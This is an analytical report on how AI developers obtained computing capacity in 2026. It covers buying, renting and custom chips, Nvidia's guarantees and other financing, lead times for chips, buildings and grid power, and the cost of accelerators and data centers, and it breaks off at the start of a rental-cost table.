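Buying gives a company the most control. In August 2026 Nvidia announced that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, would deploy 2 million additional GPUs between that quarter and July 2028, an average of 250,000 a quarter. Nvidia's description leaves unclear how many AWS is obliged to take, so the figure is best read as announced capacity. AWS will own the chips, so it bears the risk that some will sit idle if customer demand falls.

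AWS mainly rents computing capacity to AI developers, most of which can't afford purchases on this scale. SpaceXAI is an exception and trains its models at its own Colossus 2 site. Other developers may be moving toward owning their sites too. Nvidia attributed part of its growth in the October quarter to AI labs that had begun building their own data centers, according to IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027*.

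A developer that rents chips avoids the purchase price but gives up flexibility. Large rental contracts are usually "take-or-pay", meaning that the customer pays for the reserved capacity whether or not it uses it. In November 2025 OpenAI and AWS announced a contract worth $38 billion over seven years. OpenAI could start using AWS's existing Nvidia chips immediately, and the companies aimed to have all the capacity in place by the end of 2026. A take-or-pay contract divides the risk between the cloud company, which has to build on time and keep the machines running, and the developer, which has to keep paying even if its revenue falls short. If the developer goes bankrupt, however, the cloud company bears all the risk.

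Renting is also the quickest way to get capacity when some already exists, but by August 2026 Nvidia said its chips were fully used in every cloud. New rental capacity then depended on new construction. Nvidia expected neoclouds to have 8 gigawatts installed by the end of 2026, up from about 3 gigawatts a year earlier.

### Using Google's chips or designing new ones

A developer can also reduce its dependence on Nvidia. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of Google's TPUs, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. It expected well over a gigawatt of this capacity to come online in 2026. The announcement did not include a minimum number of TPUs.

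Firmer evidence came two months later from Broadcom, which helps Google design TPUs and supplies them. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, said that Anthropic had ordered $10 billion of TPU systems and then another $11 billion, with the second order due for delivery in late 2026. These are priced contracts for hardware, but they add no capacity until the systems are delivered. Google bears the cost of owning the TPUs that Anthropic rents through Google's cloud, but when Anthropic orders whole systems, more of the risk of idle hardware falls on Anthropic or whoever finances the purchase.

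OpenAI has gone further and designed its own chip. In October 2025 it announced a plan with Broadcom to deploy 10 gigawatts of OpenAI-designed accelerators between the second half of 2026 and the end of 2029. Designing a chip carries the most technical risk of the four routes, since a flawed or late chip can waste years of work. The developer also has to find uses for the chips itself, because few other companies could take them over.

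By August 2026 OpenAI was talking publicly about a chip called Jalapeño. An analyst on Nvidia's earnings call cited OpenAI's claim that the chip outperformed Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, replied that many custom chips only do inference, for a single cloud or service, while Nvidia's chips work for every stage of AI development and in any cloud. He was defending his own product, but the difference matters to a buyer that may need to resell or repurpose its chips. A chip limited to inference could still increase OpenAI's training capacity by freeing Nvidia chips that would otherwise serve users.

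The component shortage also limits custom chips, because they need the same memory and much of the same wafer capacity as Nvidia's. Designing a custom chip adds to the total supply of computing power only if Broadcom has reserved parts that would otherwise go unused, or if the chip provides more computing power from the same parts.

The gap between announcements and working chips is widest for OpenAI. In 2025 Nvidia announced a partnership to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of its systems for OpenAI. In August 2026 it put OpenAI's "existing and planned commitments" at about 12 gigawatts through 2030, which includes both contracts and intentions. The Broadcom plan brings the total to about 22 gigawatts. In November 2026 the largest known AI data center was still below 1 gigawatt.

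### How Nvidia helps its customers borrow

Developers' plans have grown faster than their ability to borrow. Lenders want a tenant who can credibly promise to pay rent for decades, and most AI developers have had large revenues for only a few years. In an earlier annual report, NVIDIA warned that companies with less capital might struggle to finance large projects, which could delay deployments. By 2026, NVIDIA was using its own credit to help such companies.

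It does this mainly through guarantees, which commit it to pay if someone else fails to. By October 2026, Nvidia's guarantees exposed it to payments of up to $118 billion, including $105 billion related to PORTS-Pike, a campus in Ohio. SB Energy, a company in the SoftBank group, is developing the site. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026) reports that OpenAI will lease nine buildings there, with about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity, for 20 years, and that, with limited exceptions, the buildings will contain only Nvidia equipment.

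Nvidia's guarantee for each building takes effect once the building is ready for use. Nvidia expects the first guarantee to take effect in fiscal 2029, which starts in February 2028, about a year and a half after it signed them. Its exposure grows with each new building to a maximum of $105 billion, then shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. Nvidia says it has paid nothing under any of its guarantees. OpenAI has contracted for this capacity but can't train anything there yet.

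The guarantee covers the land, power and buildings, but the chips must be paid for separately. Nvidia estimates that each generation of its equipment at the site could include about 1.5 million GPUs and bring in $150 billion to $200 billion, according to industry analyst Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27*. That explains why Nvidia was willing to back the rent. In return for the guarantee, it gets a site where OpenAI will have to use its chips, possibly through several upgrades. Nvidia also has an option to support another 3.8 gigawatts there.

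Nvidia's other guarantees rose from $3.5 billion in July to about $13 billion in October. In August it said it would support the credit of another, unnamed AI lab for nearly 2 gigawatts of capacity. That commitment may account for some of the increase.

Before financing a neocloud's data center, lenders usually want one reliable customer to agree to rent all of it for many years. Nvidia can instead promise to pay for part of the capacity, in exchange for a share of any rental revenue above that guaranteed minimum. Suppose Nvidia guarantees $400 million a year at a data center that could earn $1 billion. If customers pay only $300 million, Nvidia pays the other $100 million. If they pay $900 million, Nvidia gets a share of the $500 million above the minimum.

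Nvidia had $32 billion of these commitments in October 2026. They depend on the neoclouds raising the rest of the money and installing the equipment, and some shrink or lapse if the neoclouds don't do this on time. The $32 billion therefore can't be counted as funded capacity.

Nvidia also invests directly in frontier AI labs, and had put nearly $50 billion into them by August. Across all companies, it bought $42.4 billion of shares in the six months to July, up from $1.2 billion in the same period of 2025. Its commitments to rent computing from cloud companies and lease data centers rose from $74 billion to $102 billion between July and October. Nvidia says these mainly support its own research, but it expects to pass some of the leases on to other companies.

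Nvidia and six financial firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, plan to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure. The arrangements still depended on final agreements when Verdict reported on them.

### Is the financing circular?

Critics worry that Nvidia is paying for its own sales. If it invests $10 billion in a developer that spends the money on Nvidia chips, its revenue rises even though the money came from Nvidia. The sale is real, but it's weaker evidence of demand than a sale to a company spending its own profits. Peddie says that Nvidia is turning into a finance company and that the deals raise real concerns about circular financing. Fortune (2026) reported that investors were also uneasy after reports in July that Nvidia might guarantee as much as $250 billion for OpenAI in Ohio. The guarantee it signed a month later was for less than half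 that amount.

In August, Tunguz put Nvidia's supply commitments, guarantees, leases and equity stakes at $581 billion, including $101 billion of equity in startups and neoclouds that buy its chips. The total measures how much Nvidia has staked on AI demand, but its probable loss is smaller, because it can normally sell the parts it has committed to buy at a profit and pays on a guarantee only if a customer defaults.

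Nvidia expected the criticism and answered it on the August call. Kress said that outside lenders still assess every neocloud deal for themselves and that "we're not making loans". She called the investments in AI labs a small fraction of the cash Nvidia expected to generate. She argued that if a customer fails, Nvidia can redeploy the chips to another because they work for every model. She expected the labs that need Nvidia's financial support to account for only about a quarter of its business the following year, with the rest coming from investment-grade companies or customers backed by one.

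Her point about loans is correct, but Nvidia still carries some of the risk it would have carried as the lender. A bank that lends to a neocloud because Nvidia has guaranteed its minimum revenue is relying partly on Nvidia's credit. The argument about redeploying chips is stronger. While other customers are waiting, one developer's failure would cost Nvidia little because another customer would take its place. The argument is much less reassuring if demand falls across the industry, because nobody would want the spare chips, tenants would be more likely to default, the shares would lose value, and Nvidia would still owe its suppliers.

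A quarter of the business is also enough to affect the shortage. If Nvidia's fiscal 2027 sales are set at 100, then on the August figures customers wanted 200 in the following year and Nvidia could supply 170. A quarter of 170 is about 42, and without those orders demand would be at most 158, less than Nvidia could supply. This exaggerates the effect, because some of the supported labs would surely find money elsewhere. Still, it suggests that other buyers have to wait partly because Nvidia is willing to lend its credit, and that withdrawing it could quickly free chips for them.

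The Ohio guarantees can't cost Nvidia anything before the first building is ready, in fiscal 2029 at the earliest. If demand fell before then, the larger problem would be the $272 billion it has promised to pay its suppliers by January 2028.

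## How long an order takes to become a working cluster

A cluster can't train a model until it has chips mounted in racks, a building that can cool them and electricity to run them. Developers usually arrange all three at the same time, so the slowest decides when the cluster can start work:

time to operation = longest of (chips, building, power) + installation

A developer that lacks electricity gains nothing by paying for faster chip delivery. Ambition Capital's *The Race for the Warm Shell*, an investment newsletter, quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, complaining that chips were sitting in inventory because he had no finished, powered buildings for them. By late 2026 chips were also scarce, and a developer's longest wait depended mostly on what it already had.

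### Chips and racks

Nvidia's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack containing 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 host processors. An order for 100,000 GPUs is therefore about 1,390 racks. The buyer first waits for Nvidia to allocate it a share of supply. The chips take about 16 weeks from processor wafer to finished accelerator, and a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro then assembles and tests the racks.

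Assembly is quick. Supermicro's *Built to Accelerate* claims a US capacity of more than 5,000 racks a month, enough to build 1,390 racks in just over a week if the parts were available. Any wait beyond the 16 weeks is therefore mostly for parts or for a place in the queue.

Published lead times for 2026 range from about three months to a year and a half, partly because they measure different things. *Extended Lead Times and a Worsening Memory Crisis*, by the distributor Vipera, gives 14 to 26 weeks for Nvidia's B200 and B300 accelerators on their own. *Server Price Increases 2026* (Protasov, 2026) gives 32 to 52 weeks for complete AI servers and 6 to 10 weeks for ordinary servers. Protasov got these figures from the integrators that build the systems, and he found that no large server maker publishes its own. His employer sells refurbished servers, so it benefits when buyers expect long waits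 for new ones.

The newsletter Daily AI Bites gives a lead time of 52 weeks for a rack of 72 GB300 chips and 14 to 18 months for large deployments. It attributes the delays to electricity, so the longer figure probably includes the wait for a powered site. Ambition Capital reports that Nvidia allocates its most advanced chips to customers who commit 12 to 18 months ahead. This reservation period can be much longer than the time needed to make the chips.

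Dell's accounts offer a rough check. The company shipped $22 billion of AI servers in the quarter to October 30, 2026, and ended it with $132.3 billion of unfilled orders for nearly 100 sites, according to Observer's *Michael Dell Races to Deliver a $132 Billion A.I. Server Backlog* (2026). At that pace, the backlog would take 18 months to clear. A new customer would probably wait less, because Dell's shipments are growing and many buyers have asked for delivery in stages as their sites are finished.

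The queue is also getting longer. Dell took $60.2 billion of new AI orders in the quarter, almost three times what it shipped. Its chief operating officer, Jeff Clarke, expects demand to be further ahead of supply in 2027 than in 2026, according to AskTraders' *Dell Doubles Revenue to $54.94bn on AI Servers and Raises Outlook* (2026). For a buyer without a reservation, 32 to 52 weeks seems a reasonable range to plan on, though it is based on integrators' own reports.

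Waiting for cheap parts can delay the use of expensive ones. TrendForce expected the wait for power-management chips to grow from 21–26 weeks to 35–40 weeks, and the wait for the chips that monitor a server's circuit board to reach 21–26 weeks. These figures apply mainly to ordinary servers. AI server makers may wait less because suppliers have been giving priority to AI orders.

Governments can stop finished racks from leaving the factory. In late November 2026 Dell told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that it couldn't ship their servers, because Nvidia had told its partners to hold shipments while they worked through new US export rules, according to a Financial Times report cited by Observer.

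### Delays when a new generation arrives

Lead times are least reliable when Nvidia changes products. In April 2026, TrendForce's *Rubin Faces Delay Risks Amid Ongoing Supply Chain Adjustments* (2026) cut Rubin's expected share of Nvidia's high-end GPU shipments that year from 29% to 22%. It attributed the cut to testing of the new HBM4 memory, a change of network chips, much higher power consumption and more demanding liquid cooling. Technical problems with racks for Blackwell, the previous generation, also disrupted production from the end of 2024 until suppliers solved them in 2025, according to the Financial Times as relayed by TweakTown's *NVIDIA suppliers solve AI rack issues* (2025).

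Nvidia then sold nearly $20 billion of Rubin systems in the quarter to October 25, the first quarter with production shipments, and called the launch its fastest ever for a product. Those sales were just under 19% of its data-center revenue, close to the roughly 20% that Colette Kress forecast in August, according to Exame's *Nvidia mais que dobra receita de data centers* (2026).

TrendForce may still have been right to expect a delay despite this strong quarter, because a late product can sell quickly and TrendForce was forecasting units for the whole of 2026. Even its lowered forecast may have been too high. Based on Nvidia's reported results and its forecast for the current quarter, data-center revenue for the fiscal year should be about $390 billion. For Rubin to make up 22% of that, its sales would have to more than triple in a single quarter. Revenue is only a rough guide to units,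 but Rubin's share of units would be higher than its share of revenue only if it sold for less than the average price of Nvidia's other data-center products.

For most developers, the Rubin delay changed which chips they got more than how many. TrendForce raised its forecast for Blackwell's share of shipments from 61% to 71%, but lowered its forecast for growth in total high-end shipments only from 26.8% to about 26%. Buyers that had designed their clusters around Rubin had to wait, while those that accepted Blackwell lost little time.

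### The building

On open land, builders clear and level the site, lay foundations, put up the frame and roof, and then install cooling and electrical equipment. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about 2.1 years to build.

Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to measure build times for a group of large US sites. It counts from when land clearing or construction becomes visible to when the whole campus reaches a gigawatt of power capacity. It treats a site as operational when documents or images show that the site is drawing power, or that a finished building has its cooling and power equipment. Without direct evidence, it assumes that operation begins 150 days after the roof is complete, which allows time to fit out the interior and install racks and networks. If cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, Epoch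 AI waits for evidence of that equipment before counting the site as operational.

Power capacity is the hardest part to judge from above. Epoch AI estimates it partly from the size of the cooling equipment, and the true cooling capacity could be half or twice the estimate. In two cases where Epoch AI knew the real figure, its estimates were almost exact. The 2.1-year figure also leaves out the time spent finding land, getting permits and negotiating for electricity before construction starts. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said going from breaking ground to a working AI supercomputer takes about three years in the United States, though he was arguing that America builds too slowly.

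In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, Epoch AI found that sites took, or planned to take, between 1 and 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt. The shortest time was a projection by xAI (now SpaceXAI) for its own site, Colossus 2. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to pass a gigawatt in February 2026, followed by sites for Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI by July. In November 2026 it still described the largest data centers as approaching a gigawatt. If that is right, Colossus 2 has taken well over the projected 12 months, and probably more than 20. But Ambition Capital says that Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, passed a gigawatt in March. Epoch AI and Ambition Capital may be counting power differently.

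Even so, construction itself has become faster. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) used weekly satellite images to track 138 US projects scheduled to open in 2025, which made up 82% of the capacity added that year. The median project finished five months sooner than older planning models assumed, and large campuses were built at least as fast as small ones.

This seems to conflict with Epoch AI's 2025 article *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, which estimated that every tenfold increase in a developer's computing adds about a year to its lead time. The article gave lead times of 1 to 2 years for a $3 billion data center and 2 to 3 years for one costing $10 billion to $30 billion. But its estimates include power plants and chip factories, while SynMax, which sells construction tracking, measured only the building work. A large data center may be built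 as quickly as a small one but wait longer for electricity.

SynMax's results also apply only to projects that break ground. Companies had announced nearly 600 projects, with more than 30 gigawatts of capacity, to open in 2026. By April, SynMax thought about 200 projects with 10 gigawatts were likely to open that year. A forecast that relied on the announced opening dates would therefore include about three times as much capacity as SynMax expected.

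### The fastest documented build

xAI's first Colossus cluster, in Memphis, had 100,000 GPUs running after 122 days in 2024. The company had been told to expect 24 months, according to the investment firm BOND. The 122 days may leave out the search for a site and any earlier wait for chips.

xAI saved the most time by leasing an empty Electrolux factory instead of constructing a building. The factory already had a heavy-duty floor, loading bays and industrial zoning. xAI brought in 35 mobile gas turbines because the local utility could supply only 8 megawatts at first. Dell and Supermicro delivered the racks with cooling pipes already fitted, and training began 19 days after the first rack arrived.

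Other developers can copy some of this. CoreWeave bought a former Merck campus in New Jersey that had its own substation, and is spending around $1.2 billion to convert it. Meta put up five large tents at its Prometheus campus in Ohio in about three months, so that it could install GPUs before the permanent buildings were ready. SynMax found that Meta's average project was still slower than the industry average. Meta's projects that used tents were fast, but SynMax treats them as outliers with a higher operating risk.

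### Electric power

Before connecting a large site to the grid, a utility has to study whether its lines and substations can carry the load, then design and build any upgrades needed. The newsletter Ambition Capital says this took two to three years in 2024 and takes four to seven in many of the main AI markets in 2026. These figures are for crowded regions, and developers may wait less elsewhere. In Santa Clara, California, nearly 100 megawatts of completed data centers had no power because the grid still needed upgrading.

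A developer can save years by taking over an existing grid connection. Google's 850-megawatt campus in Texas uses one belonging to the power company AES, along with new solar and wind farms, and Google aims to open the campus in 18 months. Researchers at GridLab and UC Berkeley estimate that power plants across the US have almost 800 gigawatts of connections that new projects could reuse, including about 200 gigawatts by 2030.

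Many developers generate their own power on site, usually from natural gas. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that gas is relatively cheap, can supply power all day and uses plants that are fairly quick to build. But choosing gas saves less time than it did a few years ago. Ambition Capital puts the wait for heavy-duty turbines at five to six years. Smaller turbines derived from aircraft engines also have a backlog: GE Vernova took 46 orders in the first three quarters of 2025 and delivered 16.

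On-site power saved about 1,740 days compared with a standard grid connection in 2022 but about 480 days by 2026, according to the same newsletter. Crusoe, a data-center developer, estimates that it also roughly doubles the cost of a site, from $9–11 billion to $19.2 billion per gigawatt. US companies had announced 90 gigawatts of on-site power, but only about 2% of it was running.

Temporary equipment can fill part of the gap. Suppliers can install fuel cells in 55 to 90 days, and mobile turbines arrive on trailers. For Colossus 2, xAI kept 27 turbines on their trailers so that they would count as temporary and avoid the permits that fixed plants need, but a regulator could require permits for trailer-mounted turbines too.

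Every large site also needs transformers to lower the voltage from the transmission lines. Tunguz, in *The AI Cost Stack*, expects new turbine production lines and more than $2 billion of expansions at US transformer factories to start delivering in 2027 and 2028. Until then, developers have to compete for existing output. Some pay to finish sooner. The data-center company QTS spent $55.1 million to bring one project forward by four months, or nearly $14 million for each month saved.

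Policy can speed up grid connections or pause them. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate electricity, gave six regional grid operators 60 days to create a fast track for projects above 20 megawatts. Developers must pay for any grid upgrades their projects require. Texas paused grid approvals in August. Neon Vagabond's *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* reports that the utility AEP had earlier paused all new data-center connections in Ohio because data centers were going up much faster than power lines. New transmission lines take about a decade to build. A developer can't pay to get around a pause except by generating its own power or moving to another site.

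### Installation

Tom's Hardware reports Nvidia's claim that its hyperscale partners brought Vera Rubin systems into production in about one month, twice as fast as the previous Grace Blackwell generation. These partners were the most experienced customers and already had data halls with power.

Dell says it can get a rack running within six hours of delivery, but a working cluster takes much longer. Technicians have to connect more than a thousand racks, test the network between them, and find parts that fail only under load. Power and cooling systems also have to work together for the first time. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had outages lasting several days in its first winter because power and cooling equipment failed, according to reporting by The Information that Ambition Capital cites. Dell claims that on large installations its preparation lets customers produce a model's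 first output four to six weeks sooner, which suggests that other suppliers take considerably longer than a month to install a cluster.

One to two months is therefore a reasonable estimate for an experienced team with a finished building. Epoch AI's figure of 150 days is longer because it counts from when the roof is on and includes fitting out the interior.

### Three developers on the same day

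Suppose three developers each decide on December 1, 2026 to add 100,000 of Nvidia's newest accelerators. Nvidia puts the Ohio campus that OpenAI will lease at about 1.5 million GPUs and 4.25 gigawatts, which is about 2.8 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling and other equipment. Each developer therefore needs roughly 280 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized power plant produces.

| | Rents existing capacity | Has a powered building | Starts from bare land |
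|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | already installed | 32–52 weeks | 32–52 weeks |
| Building | ready | ready | 1–2 years |
| Power | connected | connected | up to 18 months with a reused connection; 4–7 years in a crowded grid queue |
| Installation | little or none | 1–2 months | 1–2 months |
| Full cluster starts work | January 2027, if the capacity is free | August 2027 to January 2028 | 2028 or early 2029; 2031 to early 2034 if it has to wait for the grid |

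The date a cluster will be ready is least certain for renters. In 2025 a customer could book a few hundred GPUs from a cloud company with a few days' notice, and Epoch AI treated the lead time for renting as zero. The ordinary booking systems had a limit of about 512 GPUs on Amazon's cloud and 1,024 TPUs on Google's. Renting 100,000 chips requires a negotiated contract with an owner who has that many to spare, and few do while every cloud's Nvidia chips are fully used. By November 2026, customers renewing multiyear rentals of the older Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026).

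If the cloud company has no spare capacity, it has to order chips too, and the renter waits about as long as the developer with its own building. AWS supplied OpenAI with some chips at once under their 2025 contract, which allowed about 14 months for the rest. On that schedule, the renter would have part of its cluster in December 2026 and all of it in early 2028.

The second developer's start date depends almost entirely on its place in the chip queue. With a reservation, it might receive accelerators in 14 weeks, the low end of Vipera's range, and start work in spring 2027. If it had to wait 18 months, the worst case that Dell's backlog suggests, it would start in summer 2028. Another six-month delay to Rubin would delay the cluster by six months too, unless the developer accepted Blackwell chips.

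A similar slip might not delay the third developer. If its building takes two years, it has about a year to spare on chips, and it should schedule delivery for late 2028 to avoid paying for hardware that sits in a warehouse. Its schedule depends on electricity. With a reused grid connection or temporary turbines, the cluster could start running soon after the building is finished, but with an ordinary place in a crowded connection queue, it could be without power into the 2030s. Buying an old factory with a substation would save this developer more time than any priority Nvidia could give it.

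## What accelerators cost to buy and to rent

The price of a working cluster includes the components, the chip designer's margin, the rack, the network, the building and the power supply. Outsiders have to estimate nearly all of these, because the companies that buy this hardware seldom publish what they paid.

### From components to a rack

Epoch AI estimates that the components of an H200 cost $3,480. For the H100, which has the same processor and less memory, Epoch AI uses a selling price of $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. Components therefore came to roughly 13% of the price, and most of the rest was Nvidia's profit. Nvidia's overall gross margin was lower than those figures imply, at 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Production costs also include circuit boards, assembly, testing and unsold stock, and some of Nvidia's other products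 probably have lower margins.

Components have since become much more expensive. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* puts the parts in a Vera Rubin "Superchip", a module with two GPUs and one host processor, at $38,902. Memory accounts for $24,297 of that. Morgan Stanley estimates that Nvidia will charge large cloud companies $55,000 per Rubin GPU and $5,000 per host processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485 percent*. At those prices, the module would sell for $115,000, and parts would make up about a third of the price. The comparison with the H200 isn't exact, because the module includes a host processor with its own 1.5 terabytes of memory. If Nvidia bills for that memory separately, parts make up a smaller share of the total price.

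Most buyers pay for whole servers or racks. The table uses estimates from SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* and from two banks. Bernstein's figure comes from Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*.

| System | Estimator | Price | Price per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server, 8 GPUs | SemiAnalysis | $190,000 | $23,750 |
| GB200 rack, 72 GPUs | SemiAnalysis | $3.1 million | $43,000 |
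| GB300 rack, 72 GPUs | Morgan Stanley | about $4 million | $56,000 |
| Vera Rubin rack, 72 GPUs | Morgan Stanley | $7.8 million | $108,000 |
| Vera Rubin rack, 72 GPUs | Bernstein | $9.1 million | $126,000 |

These are the prices that large cloud companies pay. PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148* states this explicitly for Morgan Stanley's Rubin figure, which some reports had treated as Nvidia's own cost. Smaller buyers usually pay more, and even the prices for large buyers are quite uncertain. For example, a complete H100 server costs less per chip than Epoch AI's price for the chip alone. For the GB300 rack, *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*, from the venture capital firm Wing, cites reports of $6 million to $6.5 million, about 50% more than Morgan Stanley's estimate.

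GPUs account for about $2.5 million of the GB300 rack and almost $4 million of the Rubin rack, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*, but their share of the rack's cost fell from around 60% to about half. Racks also need storage and a network to connect them. Including these, SemiAnalysis estimates that an H100 server costs $250,000 (about $31,000 per GPU) and a GB200 rack costs $3.9 million (about $54,000 per GPU).

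### The cost of a gigawatt

In November 2025 Bernstein estimated that a gigawatt of data-center capacity filled with GB200 racks costs about $35 billion, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). The dollar amounts below are calculated from Bernstein's percentages, and the building's share is the remainder after the other items are subtracted.

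| Part of the data center | Share | Cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 39% | $13.7 billion |
| Networking | 13% | $4.6 billion |
| Host processors, storage and other computing hardware | about 6% | $2 billion |
| Power and cooling equipment | almost a third | $11–12 billion |
| Building and everything else | about a tenth | $3–4 billion |

Nvidia's gross profit is about 29% of the total cost, or $10 billion per gigawatt. Custom accelerators have lower margins, but Bernstein thinks they would reduce the total by only about 19%, since the site needs much the same building and power equipment whichever chips it uses.

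Epoch AI estimates the cost at $44 billion per gigawatt, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Most of the gap from Bernstein's estimate seems to come from what each counts as a gigawatt. Epoch AI counts only server power and leaves out the electricity used for cooling. Bernstein puts the cost at $5.9 million per rack, so its $35 billion would pay for about 5,900 racks, with 169 kilowatts available for each. A GB300 rack draws only 132 to 140 kilowatts, according to the Supermicro data sheet that Wing cites, so the rest is presumably for cooling and other equipment. Dividing Bernstein's $35 billion by the power of the racks alone gives $42 billion to $45 billion per gigawatt, a range that includes Epoch AI's estimate.

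Nvidia told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt costs $50 billion to $60 billion. Bernstein explained that Nvidia was looking ahead to later chips with higher prices per rack, and figures published since then support this. Nvidia's expected revenue from each generation of its equipment at the Ohio campus works out at $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt. That is $100,000 to $133,000 per GPU, a range that includes both banks' prices for Vera Rubin racks. With another $11 billion to $14 billion for the building and power equipment, a gigawatt would cost $46 billion to $61 billion. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* gives an estimate near the low end of that range.

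For a site built in 2027, $50 billion per gigawatt is therefore a more realistic planning figure than $35 billion. A gigawatt of newer hardware also does far more computation.

### Why computation gets cheaper while chips get more expensive

A newer chip can cost more than its predecessor and still deliver more computation per dollar. SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB200 costs 1.6 to 1.7 times as much per GPU as an H100, including its share of networking and storage. Its peak 8-bit rate is about 2.5 times the H100's, so a dollar buys roughly 50% more peak arithmetic. In constant dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, but Epoch AI calculates that it does roughly 200 times the work, which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective.

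Epoch AI measures the trend across 24 kinds of accelerator with this formula:

performance per dollar = combined peak performance of all chips sold in a quarter ÷ total spending on them

Peak performance here means total processing performance, which is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Because of this multiplication, a chip doesn't score higher merely by switching to shorter, less precise numbers. Epoch AI gives more weight to chips that sell widely and adjusts all prices for inflation.

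By this measure, the average dollar bought about 49% more performance each year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval: 36–66%). At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, but it actually grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled in a year.

The jump came from customers switching to Blackwell chips (the GB200 and GB300), which rose from 20% of the spending that Epoch AI tracked in the last quarter of 2024 to 79% a year later. The performance per dollar of any one chip barely changed, because most prices stayed the same for as long as the chip was on sale. A developer that has to order just before a new generation arrives therefore gets much less for its money than the smooth trend suggests.

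A chip's rated peak performance can differ a lot from the useful work it does. SemiAnalysis' *AI Value Capture* says Blackwell chips in 2026 produced 30 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per second on leading models as the previous generation had a year earlier. Part of that gain came from better software, and the figure is for inference, so it can't be applied directly to training.

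Epoch AI's average also combines the prices customers pay for Nvidia's chips with the prices Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners for their own chips. On that basis, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e in late 2025 bought 5.9 times as much peak performance as a dollar spent on an H100, while a dollar spent on a GB300 bought 2.3 times as much. The TPU figure is based on Google's cost, so it leaves out the margin that a developer pays when renting the chip from Google.

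The trend's biggest limitation is that the sales data behind it stop in December 2025, before the sharpest increases in memory prices and before Rubin shipped. Epoch AI still listed 49% as the current rate in November 2026. Morgan Stanley's estimates imply that a Rubin rack costs 95% more than a GB300 rack. If a year separates the two, a Rubin rack would have to do about 2.9 times as much work to stay on the trend. *Burry Was Right About the Chips. He Didn't Know About the Software*, a newsletter from coai, puts Rubin's inference performance at five times Blackwell's, which would be enough if the same gain held for training.

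### Memory prices and Nvidia's margin

Memory is the main reason prices are rising. According to SemiAnalysis, memory prices rose sixfold in about a year. Morgan Stanley attributes $2 million of the Rubin rack's price to memory, more than five times as much as in the GB300 rack. That increase accounts for over two-fifths of the price difference between the two racks.

Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to 71–72% in the quarter to January 2027 because it is still honoring the lower prices in existing orders, Tom's Hardware reports. On expected revenue of $130 billion, that would reduce gross profit by about $4 billion. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, called this the low point for margins. Nvidia plans new prices for fiscal 2028, which begins in February 2027, and expects margins of 72–73% that year. It hasn't disclosed which products will cost more or by how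 much.

The margins give some idea of the size of the increase. At a margin of 71.5%, Nvidia spends $28.50 to produce $100 of sales. If its costs stopped rising, it could reach a margin of 72.5% by raising current prices about 4%, or get back to 74.8% by raising them about 13%.

Costs will probably keep rising. Bernstein expects the HBM4 memory in Rubin to cost $53 per gigabyte in 2027, three times its earlier price. Each Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes, so its memory would cost about $15,300, an increase of roughly $10,000. If Nvidia passed on only that increase, a $55,000 GPU would become about 18% more expensive. To keep a 72.5% margin, Nvidia would have to raise the price by $3.60 for every extra dollar of cost, or about $37,000 per GPU. Bernstein's rack estimate is around $18,000 per GPU higher than Morgan Stanley's, which is between these two increases, but the banks may also differ on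 other parts.

How far Nvidia can raise prices depends partly on the alternatives to its chips. When an analyst asked in November whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to defend its market share against the hyperscalers' own chips, Kress largely avoided the question. Developers should probably plan on higher chip prices for 2027, which makes an existing order at the old price valuable.

### What an owner has to charge

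Developers that rent pay a price per chip per hour. To break even, the owner of the chip has to charge:

hourly price = (yearly depreciation + cost of capital + power and operations) ÷ hours rented per year

Depreciation spreads the purchase price over the chip's useful life, usually in equal yearly amounts (the straight-line method). The cost of capital is the interest on borrowed money, or the return the owner's own money could have earned elsewhere.

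This example uses one H100 that costs $31,250, including its share of the server, network and storage. It assumes that capital costs 10% a year, that half the purchase price is outstanding on average, and that customers rent the chip for 90% of the year, or 7,884 hours. The chip and the equipment around it draw about 1.4 kilowatts at full load. Epoch AI assumes that a data center uses 71% of its maximum power on average and pays 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, which makes the electricity about $730 a year. On Epoch AI's construction costs, the chip's share of the building and power equipment adds about $2,230. The example leaves out staff and repairs.

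| Yearly cost of one H100 | Three-year life | Six-year life |
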